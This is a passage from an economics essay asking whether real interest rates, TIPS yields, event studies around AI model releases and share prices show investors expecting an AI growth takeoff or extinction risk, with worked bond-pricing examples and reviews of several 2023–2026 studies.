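where Y is output, K is capital and d is the part of capital that wears out each year. Suppose capital receives 40% of income, each dollar of capital produces 30 cents of output a year, and 9% of capital wears out. The return is 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.09, or 3%. If AI raises output to 40 cents per dollar of capital, the return rises to 7%, and companies compete for funds until interest rates approach that level.

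Companies start borrowing when they expect these returns, which may be years before they receive them. An investment boom therefore raises the demand for funds even if the equipment later earns too little. This demand can keep rates high only if the new capital proves as productive as companies hoped.

### A thirty-year bond

Nobody is certain of a takeoff, and uncertainty changes the result a great deal. Suppose a bond pays $100, adjusted for inflation, in 30 years and nothing before then, with ρ at 1% and γ at 1. Under ordinary growth, consumption grows by 2% a year throughout. In a takeoff, it grows by 2% a year for ten years and then by 30% a year. With continuous compounding, annual growth in the takeoff case averages (10 × 2% + 20 × 30%) ÷ 30, or 20.7%. Adding 1% for impatience gives a yield of nearly 22%.

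| Chance of takeoff | Price of the bond today | Real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40.66 | 3.0% |
| 20% | $32.56 | 3.7% |
| 50% | $20.40 | 5.3% |
| 90% | $4.20 | 10.6% |
| 100% | $0.15 | 21.7% |

A 20% chance adds only 0.7 percentage points. Averaging the growth rates would give expected growth of 5.7% and a yield of 6.7%, but buyers care about what the payment will be worth to them. After a takeoff people would be almost 500 times as rich as today, and $100 would mean so little to them that the promise of it is worth 15 cents now. Nearly all of the bond's price comes from the worlds without a takeoff. With a 20% chance of takeoff, the buyer gets an 80% chance of a bond worth $40.66 and a 20% chance of one worth almost nothing, so she pays about a fifth less. Spread over 30 years, that discount is small:

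rise in yield ≈ −ln(1 − p) ÷ 30

where p is the chance of takeoff. The approximation works until p gets close to 100%. It also hardly depends on γ. At a γ of 2 the yield without a takeoff is 5%, and a 20% chance of takeoff still adds 0.7 points.

If investors instead saw a 20% chance of extinction within the 30 years, the bond would cost $32.53, only 3 cents less than with a 20% chance of a takeoff that made them very rich.

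The yield on a 10-year bond would not change in this example, because the bond matures before growth accelerates. If investors expect a takeoff in the 2040s, 30-year yields should therefore rise relative to 10-year yields.

### From a forum post to a cross-country study

The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this argument to AI in a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They pointed out that long-term real rates were low. The American 30-year real rate averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended that year at 1.6%, and in autumn 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond with a yield of −2.4%. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were badly mistaken. They thought market prices decisively contradicted forecasts of transformative AI within ten years.

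Chow and colleagues' case is strong against anyone who thinks a takeoff is nearly certain, but weaker against someone who puts the chance at 30%. With the values in the bond example, the formula gives 3% even without AI, so something else was holding the 30-year rate at least 1.4 points below that at the end of 2022. By the approximation above, a one-in-three chance of takeoff would also add 1.4 points. If the size of the other influences is that uncertain, a low rate can't rule out such a chance. Chow and colleagues reply that growth of 30% would outweigh all other influences, but this is true only if investors are confident that it is coming.

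The post compared real yields with later growth in four countries and found that they rose together. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (November 2023) expanded the post into a paper with much more data. It measured real rates with inflation-linked bonds where these existed. For a wider group of 89 countries, it subtracted professional forecasters' inflation expectations and an estimate of government default risk from ordinary ten-year bond yields, then compared changes in the resulting real rates with changes in ten-year growth forecasts.

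When expected growth rose by one percentage point, the real interest rate rose by about half a point (0.53 on average, with estimates from 0.2 to 1). The effect was positive in every version of the calculation, but growth forecasts never explained more than a tenth of the variation in rate changes. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that many other factors affect real rates.

If the same relationship held in a takeoff, raising growth from 2% to 30% would add about 15 percentage points to the real rate. But a change that large is far outside the data behind the estimate. The main calculation leaves out cases in which growth forecasts changed by more than half a percentage point from one survey to the next, to avoid outliers. The evidence supports the direction of the effect in normal times but gives little idea of its size in a takeoff.

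The first version of the paper had an unfinished part that was meant to use announcements of new patents to show that growth expectations cause rates to rise. The abstract of the December 2024 version, reprinted in Climateer Invest's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), says that the cross-country data show a causal effect. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) reports that the 2026 version finds higher medium-term real rates where people expect faster growth and where growth turns out to be faster.

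Several earlier studies had found a weak or even negative relationship between interest rates and growth. Many used short-term rates, which central banks control. When a central bank raises them, borrowing becomes more expensive and growth slows, so high rates coincide with low growth for a year or two even if the two rise together over decades.

In early 2026, Halperin still did not think market prices reflected a takeoff. In an interview recorded in March, he discussed why the growth that Silicon Valley expects had not yet shown up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

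### Could investors profit from a mistaken price?

If long-term rates are too low, an investor can bet that they will rise, for example by borrowing bonds, selling them and buying them back later at a lower price. Chow and colleagues estimated that investors could make at least a trillion dollars from such mispricing in the Treasury market alone. They take this as a reason to trust market prices, since investors rarely ignore that much money.

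An investor who makes this bet can profit before the takeoff. In the bond example, the price falls by 20% as soon as other investors come to believe in a 20% chance, and she can take her profit then. The bet can therefore be useful even if the takeoff would leave her either dead or so rich that she didn't need the money.

But that might take a long time. If the bond she has sold yields one percentage point more than the short-term deposits where she keeps the proceeds, she loses about 1% a year, so twenty years of waiting would use up the whole gain. If the 30-year yield falls by half a point in the meantime, the bond's price rises by 16%, and her broker may demand cash or close the position. Professional investors also lose clients after a few bad years. These limits matter much less if the takeoff is near, because other investors should soon see the evidence too. I therefore trust bond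 prices more as evidence against a takeoff in the next five years than against one in the 2040s.

Anyone who made this bet at the end of 2022 has profited, because the 30-year real yield has roughly doubled since then. But the bet would have paid off whatever caused the rise, so the profit doesn't prove they were right about AI.

### Saving as a precaution

People also save because they fear becoming poorer. If growth is uncertain, the formula becomes

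r ≈ ρ + γg + x − ½γ²v

where v is the variance of growth, a measure of how widely it might differ from its average. AI could raise both g and v, which push the rate in opposite directions.

The possibility of hardship matters most, because money is worth most to people who have little. In the earlier example of a bond with a 20% chance of takeoff, there might also be a 10% chance that the saver loses her livelihood and consumes half as much in 30 years as she does today. If she does, the $100 payment will be worth almost four times as much to her as under ordinary growth. Adding this risk raises the bond's price to $43.31 and lowers its yield to 2.8%, which is below the 3.0% it would yield without AI, even though takeoff is twice as likely as hardship.

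Whether the market rate rises depends on who buys the bonds. Chow and colleagues argue that rich investors influence prices more than poor ones do, so even if AI makes only a minority very rich, that group's reluctance to save should still raise interest rates. They add that the economy could hardly grow 30% a year without benefiting most people.

In a 2026 model by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, the opposite happens. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). Andrews and Farboodi explain that this happens because AI shifts wealth towards households that own risky assets such as shares, while the households whose demand sets the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. The extra return on shares over safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%, so someone looking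 only at bonds would miss the takeoff.

Andrews and Farboodi mention two more ways in which good news about AI could lower yields. The gains could go to wealthy families who save most of their income, or faster growth could improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. They also find that yields fell around the releases of major AI models. If a takeoff could plausibly push real rates either way, low rates are much weaker evidence against a takeoff than the formula suggests.

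### New goods

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". The Ramsey rule suits growth that brings more of what people already have. A family with a hundred times its present food, clothing and furniture would get little from an extra dollar. But growth also brings new products. No amount of money could buy antibiotics in 1800. If they had been for sale, a rich person would have gained more from an extra pound.

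Suppose people expect AI to produce a treatment in 2045 that adds twenty healthy years to life and costs $500,000. They might save more to afford it, even though they also expect to be richer. Chow and colleagues accept this point, citing work by the economist Philip Trammell. If new goods keep an extra dollar as valuable as it is now, expected growth doesn't affect the real rate.

Rates would also stay the same if people cared only about their consumption relative to others'. A takeoff that made everyone equally richer would then leave each person valuing an extra dollar as much as before. Neither case seems likely to hold fully, because some of the growth would surely come as larger houses and more travel, which people value for their own sake. But to the extent that either holds, it would reduce the effective γ. Neither would weaken the effect of extinction risk, so low rates would still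 suggest that investors don't expect extinction.

### Would people spend more if they feared extinction?

Some critics doubt that a risk of extinction would raise real interest rates. They argue that people who thought humanity might not survive could plan for the future in which it did, just as a losing card player plays as if the one card that can save her is coming, because her choices matter only if it does. But unlike the card player, people deciding whether to save can also benefit from using their money now. Someone with a 50% chance of dying next year has an even chance of never spending what she saves, so it is reasonable for her to spend somewhat more today unless she cares only about the future in which she survives.

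Evidence on individuals mostly supports the theory. In Malawi, people saved more and invested more in education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But both groups faced a well-understood personal risk, and people may respond differently to a disputed danger to everyone.

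The closest historical comparison is fear of nuclear war, but Chow and colleagues contradict themselves about its effect. Their forum post says that Americans who thought war more likely during the Cold War saved less, while their November 2023 paper says that they saved more. The title of the main study, Russett and Slemrod's *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1993), supports the post. Nuclear war is an imperfect test because some people would probably survive it and badly need their savings, and because the risk of such a disaster can lower safe interest rates.

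Fear of extinction would raise real interest rates only slightly. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. If investors expected a 10% chance of extinction within 30 years, the 30-year yield would rise by 0.35 percentage points.

### Saving to own a share of AI

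An earlier model by Maresca has the opposite result to his 2026 paper. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, supposes that AI will one day replace all human labour and that whoever is rich at that moment will control more of the AI workers. A household's share is

(its capital ÷ average capital)^λ

If λ is 0, every household gets an AI worker that replaces its own lost labour, regardless of wealth. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour. Maresca takes the probabilities of when AI will arrive from either the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra or the forecasting site Metaculus. He assumes that technology improves by 1.8% a year before AI arrives and 30% a year afterwards.

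| Effect of wealth on AI labour | 1-year rate, Cotra | 1-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 0) | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| Proportional (λ = 1) | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| Stronger (λ = 4) | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

When λ is 0, the model gives the same result as Chow and colleagues. Short-term rates hardly change and long-term rates rise, because people expect to be richer later and save less. At first they even run down the economy's capital to consume more than it produces.

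When λ is 1, households save about 80% of output at first, yet interest rates rise. More saving would normally lower rates by increasing the funds available to borrow, but here capital also brings a claim on future AI labour. Suppose $100 of equipment will earn a household $2 this year and comes with a claim worth $8. Nobody would then lend $100 for less than $10 of interest. As everyone saves more, equipment becomes plentiful and earns less, but the claim keeps the interest rate high. No household gains an advantage, because all of them save equally, and each would be better off if they could agree to save less.

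The result depends on the assumption that capital counts in the contest for AI labour and money lent to others does not. If a household could sell its bonds just before AI arrived and buy a share of the AI companies, bonds would give it the same claim on AI labour as capital. Lenders would then need no compensation, and the extra saving would pull interest rates down along with the return on capital. People can usually sell a Treasury bond within a day, so I think rates on such bonds would rise less than the model predicts. The model also fixes the total amount of AI labour, although companies could build more data centres. Maresca calls the saving rates extreme and expects real households to respond less.

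His later paper says that his two models "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities", according to the newsletter Blockworks. That range runs from a safe rate near zero to a one-year rate of 16%.

### Real yields in late 2026

The United States sells bonds called TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yield is a real interest rate. On 23 November 2026, ten-year TIPS yielded 2.78% and thirty-year TIPS yielded 3.19%, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026). The ten-year yield had risen by about one percentage point in a year but was well below its record of 4.41% in January 2000.

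The Treasury's ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.92% in the ten days to 16 November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026)). Three days later, ten-year TIPS sold at auction at a yield of 2.903%, the highest for that maturity since July 2002 (*US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026)). In August, thirty-year TIPS had sold at 2.973%, the highest since 2001, though the Treasury sold no thirty-year TIPS between 2001 and 2010 (Tipswatch, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026)).

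The level of these yields is consistent with very different beliefs about AI, depending on γ. In the bond example, where γ is 1, a yield of 3.19% implies a 6% chance of takeoff. If γ is 0.5, the yield without a takeoff would be only 2%, so 3.19% would imply a 32% chance. If γ is 2, 3.19% is too low to be consistent with any chance of takeoff. Economists' estimates of γ span a wider range than 0.5 to 2.

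Looking at changes in yields over time avoids part of the problem, because people's impatience and their γ probably stay about the same from year to year. The thirty-year yield was 2.61% in December 2025 (Multpl's *30 year real interest rate* (2025)) and has risen by about 0.6 percentage points since then, less than the ten-year yield. Based on the two yields, the rate investors earn for lending between 2036 and 2056 rose from about 3.0% to 3.4%. If a growing belief in a takeoff after 2036 caused the entire increase, the probability investors assign to one would have risen by less than 10 percentage points.

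Most of the increase in yields, though, comes from rates covering the next ten years. A takeoff before 2036 could cause that, but so could several ordinary factors.

### Other reasons for the rise

Central-bank policy is probably the largest cause of this year's rise in real yields. US consumer prices rose by 3.7% in the year to September 2026, and the Federal Reserve's policy rate was 4.00%, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026). Minutes of the October meeting show that nearly all Fed officials thought further rate increases were necessary to bring inflation back to 2%, and investors expected an increase on 9 December. Tipswatch likewise attributes most of the rise in real yields to an inflation shock.

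A ten-year yield is roughly the average of the short-term rates that investors expect over those ten years, plus some compensation for risk. If they now expect real short-term rates to be two percentage points higher for five years, the ten-year yield rises by one point and the thirty-year yield by a third of a point. That would explain the whole rise in the ten-year yield and more than half of the rise in the thirty-year yield.

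Government deficits can raise long-term rates because the Treasury competes with companies for savings. The Congressional Budget Office's rule of thumb is that each percentage-point increase in federal debt relative to GDP raises interest rates by about 2 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Debt rose from about 79% of GDP in 2019 to about 100% in 2025, which would raise rates by roughly 0.4 percentage points. A single year's deficit adds only a few basis points, so deficits can't explain much of the rise in 2026 unless investors have come to expect larger ones in the future.

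Demography has mostly pushed real interest rates down. As people live longer, they save more for retirement, and when the workforce grows slowly, companies need fewer new buildings and machines. This helps explain why real rates were so low before 2022, and why comparisons with 2000 are misleading. The effect could reverse as large generations retire and spend their savings, but populations age too slowly to move yields by a percentage point in a year.

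Borrowing for data centres is different, because AI would be the cause of any rise in rates. Oracle and the four largest builders of data centres sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. The federal government borrows about six times as much in nine months at its 2025 pace of $1.8 trillion a year. The four builders plan to invest about 0.7% of world output in 2026, while the world saves roughly a quarter of its output. The companies' borrowing has probably raised real rates a little, but it would do so in a boom as well as in a takeoff.

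Some of the rise in TIPS yields may not reflect a rise in real rates. At the November auction, ordinary ten-year bonds yielded 5.05%, so they would return the same as TIPS if inflation averaged 2.15%. David Enna, who writes Tipswatch, called 2.15% a highly unlikely forecast of inflation and attributed it to the week's market turmoil. If investors actually expected 2.5% inflation, the real yield on ordinary bonds was 2.55%, and the TIPS yield overstated the real rate by about a third of a percentage point.

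### AI and the neutral rate

Central banks have to decide how much of a rise in real rates is permanent. They compare their policy rate with the neutral rate, the real short-term rate that neither speeds up nor slows the economy. The Ramsey rule implies that a lasting rise in growth should raise the neutral rate too.

Suppose the neutral rate is 1%. With a policy rate of 4.0% and inflation of 3.7%, the real policy rate is 0.3%, which is slightly too low to restrain inflation. If γ is 1 and AI raised long-term growth by one percentage point, the neutral rate would be 2%, and the same policy rate would be much too low. A central bank that missed the change would keep encouraging people to spend income they had not yet earned.

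AI could also hold down inflation by making goods and services cheaper to produce, which could be a reason for lower rates even as the neutral rate rises. Kevin Warsh predicted in the Wall Street Journal in November 2025, before he became chairman of the Federal Reserve, that AI would raise productivity and restrain prices. Which effect matters more for policy depends on whether AI increases what companies can supply before or after people start spending in anticipation of it.

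DoubleLine's *the parallel rise in real and nominal yields* (2026) quotes Fed chairman Warsh telling reporters on 29 July 2026 that nominal and real yields were "materially higher across the Treasury curve" than at the June meeting. He did not attribute the rise to AI in that remark. If AI has raised the neutral rate, long-term real yields should stay high after inflation returns to 2% and the Fed stops raising rates. If they fall back, monetary policy was the more likely cause.

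## How bond and share prices respond to AI news

Real yields rose in 2026 for several reasons, so it is hard to infer from their level what investors expect from AI. An event study tries to isolate the effect of AI news by comparing prices shortly before and after it. A single comparison is weak evidence, because a central-bank decision or a bank failure may fall in the same few weeks. But other news is about as likely to raise yields as to lower them, so its effects mostly average out over many events. If other news typically moves a yield by 35 basis points over six weeks, the average of those movements over 30 separate six-week periods is typically only about 6 basis points (35 ÷ √30), and a larger effect of AI news would start to stand out.

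Only surprises should move prices. If a new model turns out exactly as good as investors expected, its release gives them no reason to trade.

### Thirty model releases

Andrews and Farboodi studied Treasury yields around releases of flagship AI models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 release dates between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. Yields fell around the average release, by more than 10 basis points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. Yields on inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS) also fell.

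Sixteen of the 30 release dates are in 2025, which makes it hard to match a fall in yields to a particular release. If the study follows yields for 30 trading days either side of each release, an average trading day in 2025 belongs to about four windows (16 × 61 ÷ 250). A fall in mid-November could be a delayed response to GPT-5.1 or an early response to Gemini 3 Pro, which came out six days after GPT-5.1. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression that treats each day's change in yields as the sum of contributions from all nearby releases. It assumes that yields follow the same pattern around every release, which can't be quite true, but ignoring the overlap would be worse.

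Yields typically began to fall two to three weeks before the release. Some outsiders get early access to models, and rumours spread. METR received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days ahead, and British and American government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before the public could use it. A betting market on GPT-5's release date began to move four days in advance (Björkegren 2026, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*). But three weeks is a long lead for a leak, and a fall that starts so early could also have a cause other than AI.

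### How strong the evidence is

Andrews and Farboodi ran a permutation test to see whether chance could explain the falls. They replaced the real release dates with random ones, keeping the same number in each year, and repeated this 5,000 times to see how often yields moved as much. They also ran a time-shift test, which keeps the real release dates but slides the yield data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This test allows for laboratories timing their releases in response to one another, but it can use only releases up to early July 2025, so it is more likely to miss a real effect.

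The table gives p-values, the probability of a change in yields at least as large as the one observed if releases had no effect. They include a correction for testing many bonds at once, since a few would otherwise look significant by luck.

| Releases | Trading days either side | Permutation test | Time-shift test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All 30 | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
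| 17 with AI forecasts moving earlier | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| 17 with AI forecasts moving earlier | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 with AI forecasts moving later | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| 13 with AI forecasts moving later | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

For all 30 releases, only one of the four results is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. Doubling the smaller p-value from each test to account for testing two window lengths gives 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test. This evidence is suggestive, but a sceptic could reasonably attribute it to chance.

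The evidence is stronger for releases that seemed to be good news about AI progress. Metaculus users forecast when a single AI system will pass a demanding Turing test, have general robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge. Their median date moved earlier around 17 of the releases, and yields fell mainly around those. Yields also fell more when the forecast shifted more over the shorter window (corrected p-value of 0.003), but not reliably over the longer one.

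Yields did not rise around the other 13 releases. They should have risen if those releases were bad news and investors reacted symmetrically. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the news wasn't really bad. The probability on another Metaculus question, whether AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040, rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points even around the 13 releases, compared with 1.3 points around the 17. This only weakly supports their explanation, because nearly all of these changes date from 2022 and 2023, and the forecast has been above 95% ever since.

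Yields fell around the favourable releases whichever three dates Andrews and Farboodi left out, although for some combinations the fall was no longer statistically significant. The pattern therefore does not depend on any single event, including the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, which could have lowered yields by itself and came four days before the release of GPT-4 and Claude 1.

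### Why falling yields are a puzzle

If AI news makes investors expect faster growth or extinction, real yields should rise. Andrews told MIT Sloan's magazine that he had thought he and his colleagues might find growth expectations rising, and was very surprised that yields fell (*What the bond market has to say about generative AI*).

The investment firm PIMCO used a simpler method and also found that rates fell on days with AI news. It looked at the real rate for a five-year loan that starts in five years, and at the 43 days since January 2023 on which five laboratories released significant models. The rate fell by a total of about 100 basis points on those days. It rose by about 100 over the whole period, so it must have risen by about 200 on the other days. If the rate normally moves by 6 basis points a day, the total change over 43 random days would typically be about 40 in either direction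 (6 × √43), so a fall of 100 would be unusual. PIMCO manages bond funds, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that AI may be good for bonds.

Andrews and Farboodi use the Ramsey rule, r ≈ ρ + γg + x, to infer investors' beliefs from the falls in rates. Here x is the yearly probability of an event after which money stops mattering, whether extinction or unlimited abundance. Real rates on lending between ten and twenty years ahead fell by 0.098 percentage points around the average release. With γ at 2, this could mean that investors expected annual consumption growth to be 0.049 points lower (0.098 ÷ 2), that they thought an extreme outcome was 0.098 points less likely in any year, or some mixture of the two.

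The totals are hard to believe. Over 30 releases, expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, though people normally expect growth of only about 2%. The yearly probability of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 points. Unless investors raised their estimate again between releases, that probability must have been at least 2.93% in 2022, which amounts to about 59% over thirty years. By the same rule, a probability that high would have added nearly three points to real rates, yet the American 30-year real rate averaged 0.7% that year.

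A lower chance of an extreme outcome can't be the whole explanation. Extinction would make ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS equally worthless, so a lower risk of it should raise both prices by the same percentage. But long-term ordinary bonds gained more, which suggests that investors also came to expect less inflation.

Greater uncertainty about growth doesn't seem to explain the falls either. It should lower rates for the distant future more than rates for the nearer future, but Andrews and Farboodi found no such pattern. PIMCO nevertheless thinks households save more because they fear for their jobs. The simple model could leave out this effect because it treats everyone as one average consumer.

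### Who gains from AI and who buys bonds

The people who gain from AI may not be the ones who set bond prices. In Maresca's 2026 model, yields fall for this reason. Maresca describes the effect on yields as "negative and muted" in the paper's abstract, reprinted by Marginal Revolution, but the falls around AI model releases are large. The model therefore explains the direction of those falls better than their size.

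Yields could also fall if AI shifts income to the rich, who save more of it. Suppose $500 billion a year moves from workers who save 5% of it to shareholders who save 40%. Saving rises by $175 billion a year, and interest rates fall until borrowers take up the extra money. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) shows how this can lower rates over time as AI capital builds up. But in the revised version of the model, rates rise during the boom because companies need funds for construction. The theory therefore fits the falls in yields only if buyers of long-term bonds already expected lower rates after the boom.

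In the meantime, borrowing for data centres pushes yields up. The Dallas Fed (2026) estimated that AI-related bonds could add up to about an eighth as much long-term debt to the market in 2026 as the Treasury does, after adjusting for how long the bonds last. Fund managers in Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) say these bonds compete with Treasuries for buyers and raise long-term yields. Companies sell bonds throughout the year, not just when a model comes out, so their borrowing could raise yields overall even if the news of each release lowered them.

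### Better government finances

The fiscal explanation does not assume that Treasury bonds are risk-free. The government ultimately repays its lenders from tax revenue it doesn't spend on other things. Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post from April 2026, that this surplus depends heavily on growth. Slower growth reduces incomes and therefore tax revenue, but the cost of Medicare depends largely on the number of old people. By the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending.

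Faster growth has the opposite effect. Kung and Paron calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would raise the value of federal debt by $1.3 trillion and, if investors fully took it into account, lower Treasury yields by about 70 basis points, though elsewhere in their post they give 101 for the same case. With an extra half a percentage point of growth, debt would reach about 124% of GDP in 2055 instead of the officially projected 172%.

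If this explanation is right, the falls in yields are a sign of modest optimism. If yields fall by 70 basis points for each extra 0.1 percentage points of expected growth, a fall of 10 basis points requires investors to expect only about 0.014 percentage points more growth. Thirty such falls would add up to about 0.4 percentage points, which would still leave growth within its ordinary range.

Better public finances could mask the effect of a small increase in growth on bond yields, but not the effect of a widely expected takeoff. They can only remove the part of the yield that compensates lenders for inflation and other risks. The whole ten-year yield was about 5% in November 2026, and growth of 30% would add far more than that to real rates.

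Lustig (2026) supports the premise in *America's Risky Debt*, arguing that investors now pay less for the safety of Treasuries and sell them on bad fiscal news. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against an American default around model releases. The gap between corporate and Treasury yields also didn't widen around good AI news, as it might have if the government had become safer but companies had not. Default insurance doesn't cover the risk that the government will reduce the real value of its debt through inflation. But a fall in that risk can't easily explain the large falls in TIPS yields, since TIPS protect their owners from inflation.

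Bondholders might never receive the windfall. Kung and Paron point out that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years. According to Bove (2026), economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve estimate that AI could reduce US deficits by $2.2 trillion by 2036, but that disruption from AI could cancel more than half of this. Displaced workers would need support, for example, and the government would collect less tax on income that shifted from wages to capital.

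### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in the original study are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the developer. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run or modify it. Björkegren repeated the analysis with 24 closed and 23 open releases from late 2022 to 2025, using windows of 15 trading days before and after each release.

| Releases | Change in 30-year Treasury yield | p-value |
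|---|---|---|
| Closed | Falls by 13–18 basis points | 0.01 or below |
| Open-weight | Rises by 11–15 basis points | 0.04–0.08 |
| Difference between the two | 27–30 basis points | Below 0.01 |

The effect across all 47 releases is close to zero, so the implausibly large totals from the simple model mostly disappear. The rise around open releases is less robust than the difference between open and closed releases. When Björkegren used the median change instead of the mean, most of the rise was within the range that random dates produce.

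Neither capability nor country of origin explains the difference, although open models tend to be less capable and many are Chinese. Björkegren also did not find that yields fell more when Metaculus forecasts moved earlier, which casts doubt on the most striking result in Andrews and Farboodi. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, they still found that yields fell around good news, though with less statistical confidence. The two studies use different releases and methods, and with so few events it is unclear which is right about the forecasts.

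Who gains from AI could explain the difference. A closed model may mainly enrich the company that owns it, while an open one makes AI cheaper for everybody. If the buyers of safe bonds expect to share in the gains from open models, they have less reason to save, and yields rise. Open models may also encourage many more companies to borrow and invest, and expected inflation did rise around open releases and fall around closed ones. The fiscal explanation fits less well, since an open model that raises growth should improve government finances too. But economists thought of these explanations after seeing the results, so a new set of releases would test them much better.

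Event studies can't yet distinguish a takeoff from other explanations. A fall in yields after AI news is consistent with slightly faster growth, with growth that mostly benefits shareholders, and with disappointment about AI. Andrews and Farboodi conclude only that investors take the possibility of economy-wide effects seriously, which investors could also do in a boom without a takeoff.

### Why share prices are harder to read

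Share prices might seem the obvious place to look, and Kokotajlo prefers the market value of AI companies to GDP as an early sign. But a share's price depends on expected profits as well as on interest rates. If profits grow at a steady rate, the price is roughly

D ÷ (r − g)

where D is next year's payment to shareholders, r is the return they require and g is the growth rate of the payments. A share that pays $5, with r at 7% and g at 4%, is worth $167. Suppose investors become convinced that AI will speed up growth, and both r and g rise by two percentage points. The share is still worth $167, although investors have changed their minds completely about the future. If competition passes all the gains to customers, g stays at 4% while r still rises to 9%, and the price falls to $100.

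On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost a record $589 billion of market value, a week after DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor to American AI developers, released its open model R1. The release showed that capable AI could be cheaper than investors had thought. That was good news for users of AI, but investors feared it would reduce spending on Nvidia's chips.

Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in Nvidia's shares or the S&P 500 index around the 30 releases they studied. An earlier version with 15 releases showed modest increases in the index, according to MIT Sloan. Björkegren found that shares in the large American technology companies did worse around open releases than around closed ones in 2023 and 2024, but the estimates are too noisy to rely on.

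Investors may also buy AI shares as insurance against losing their livelihoods to AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), which the Federal Reserve economist Andrew Chen had AI generate, models this motive. Suppose an investor has a 10% chance of being displaced by AI, and a share will be worth $150 if she is displaced and $50 if she isn't. On average, it will be worth $60. But if each dollar is worth three times as much to her when she is displaced, she would pay up to $90 for the share (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 150 × 3), ignoring interest. By the same calculation, she would pay up to $1.20 for a safe bond that pays $1. Fear of displacement could therefore both raise AI share prices and lower bond yields, even if nobody expects larger profits.

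In an undated briefing on AI, Bivens, an economist at EPI, puts the price of American shares at about 40 times earnings. He calculates that the ratio would fall to 30 if it returned to slightly above its 1989–2019 average. Households own about $40 trillion of shares, so they would lose around $10 trillion. He thinks only very large future profits could justify such high prices.

Those profits could be far smaller than a takeoff would bring. If 30 is the normal ratio, a ratio of 40 makes sense if investors expect profits to end up a third higher than they otherwise would. Three percentage points of extra profit growth a year for ten years would be enough (1.03^10 ≈ 1.34). Profits could grow that much while the economy grew at its usual rate, either at the expense of wages or because AI companies face little competition.

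A crash in share prices would not be conclusive either. In Caballero's model, temporary optimism about AI raises share prices, which helps fund new capital. If the optimism fades early, the economy returns to where it started. If it fades after enough capital has been built, share prices fall but the capital remains, and the economy moves to a permanently higher level of capital and wages.

### What forecasters expect

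Forecasters can be asked about growth directly, which avoids the problem of inferring it from interest rates and profits. Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, noticed that Metaculus users expected rapid progress in AI but relatively little change in economic variables, including the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 who work or are looking for work.

Published economic models offer little help in choosing between these views because their assumptions differ so much. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add 0.06% a year to productivity, and Aghion and Bunel estimate 1% a year, but both estimates in effect assume that AI doesn't improve. Cunningham knew of only two forecasts that allow for much stronger AI and give concrete figures. In Korinek and Suh's forecast, GDP triples in 15 years, or grows 7.6% a year. In Epoch AI's GATE model, world output grows tenfold by 2034,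 or about 29% a year from 2025.

A flat median forecast can hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose 60% of forecasters expect growth of 2.5% in 2040 and 40% expect 30%. The median is 2.5%, the same as if nobody expected a takeoff, but the average is 13.5%. The median would start to rise only when nearly half of forecasters expected a takeoff. Averages can similarly hide disagreement about timing, because sudden jumps forecast for different dates combine into a smooth curve.

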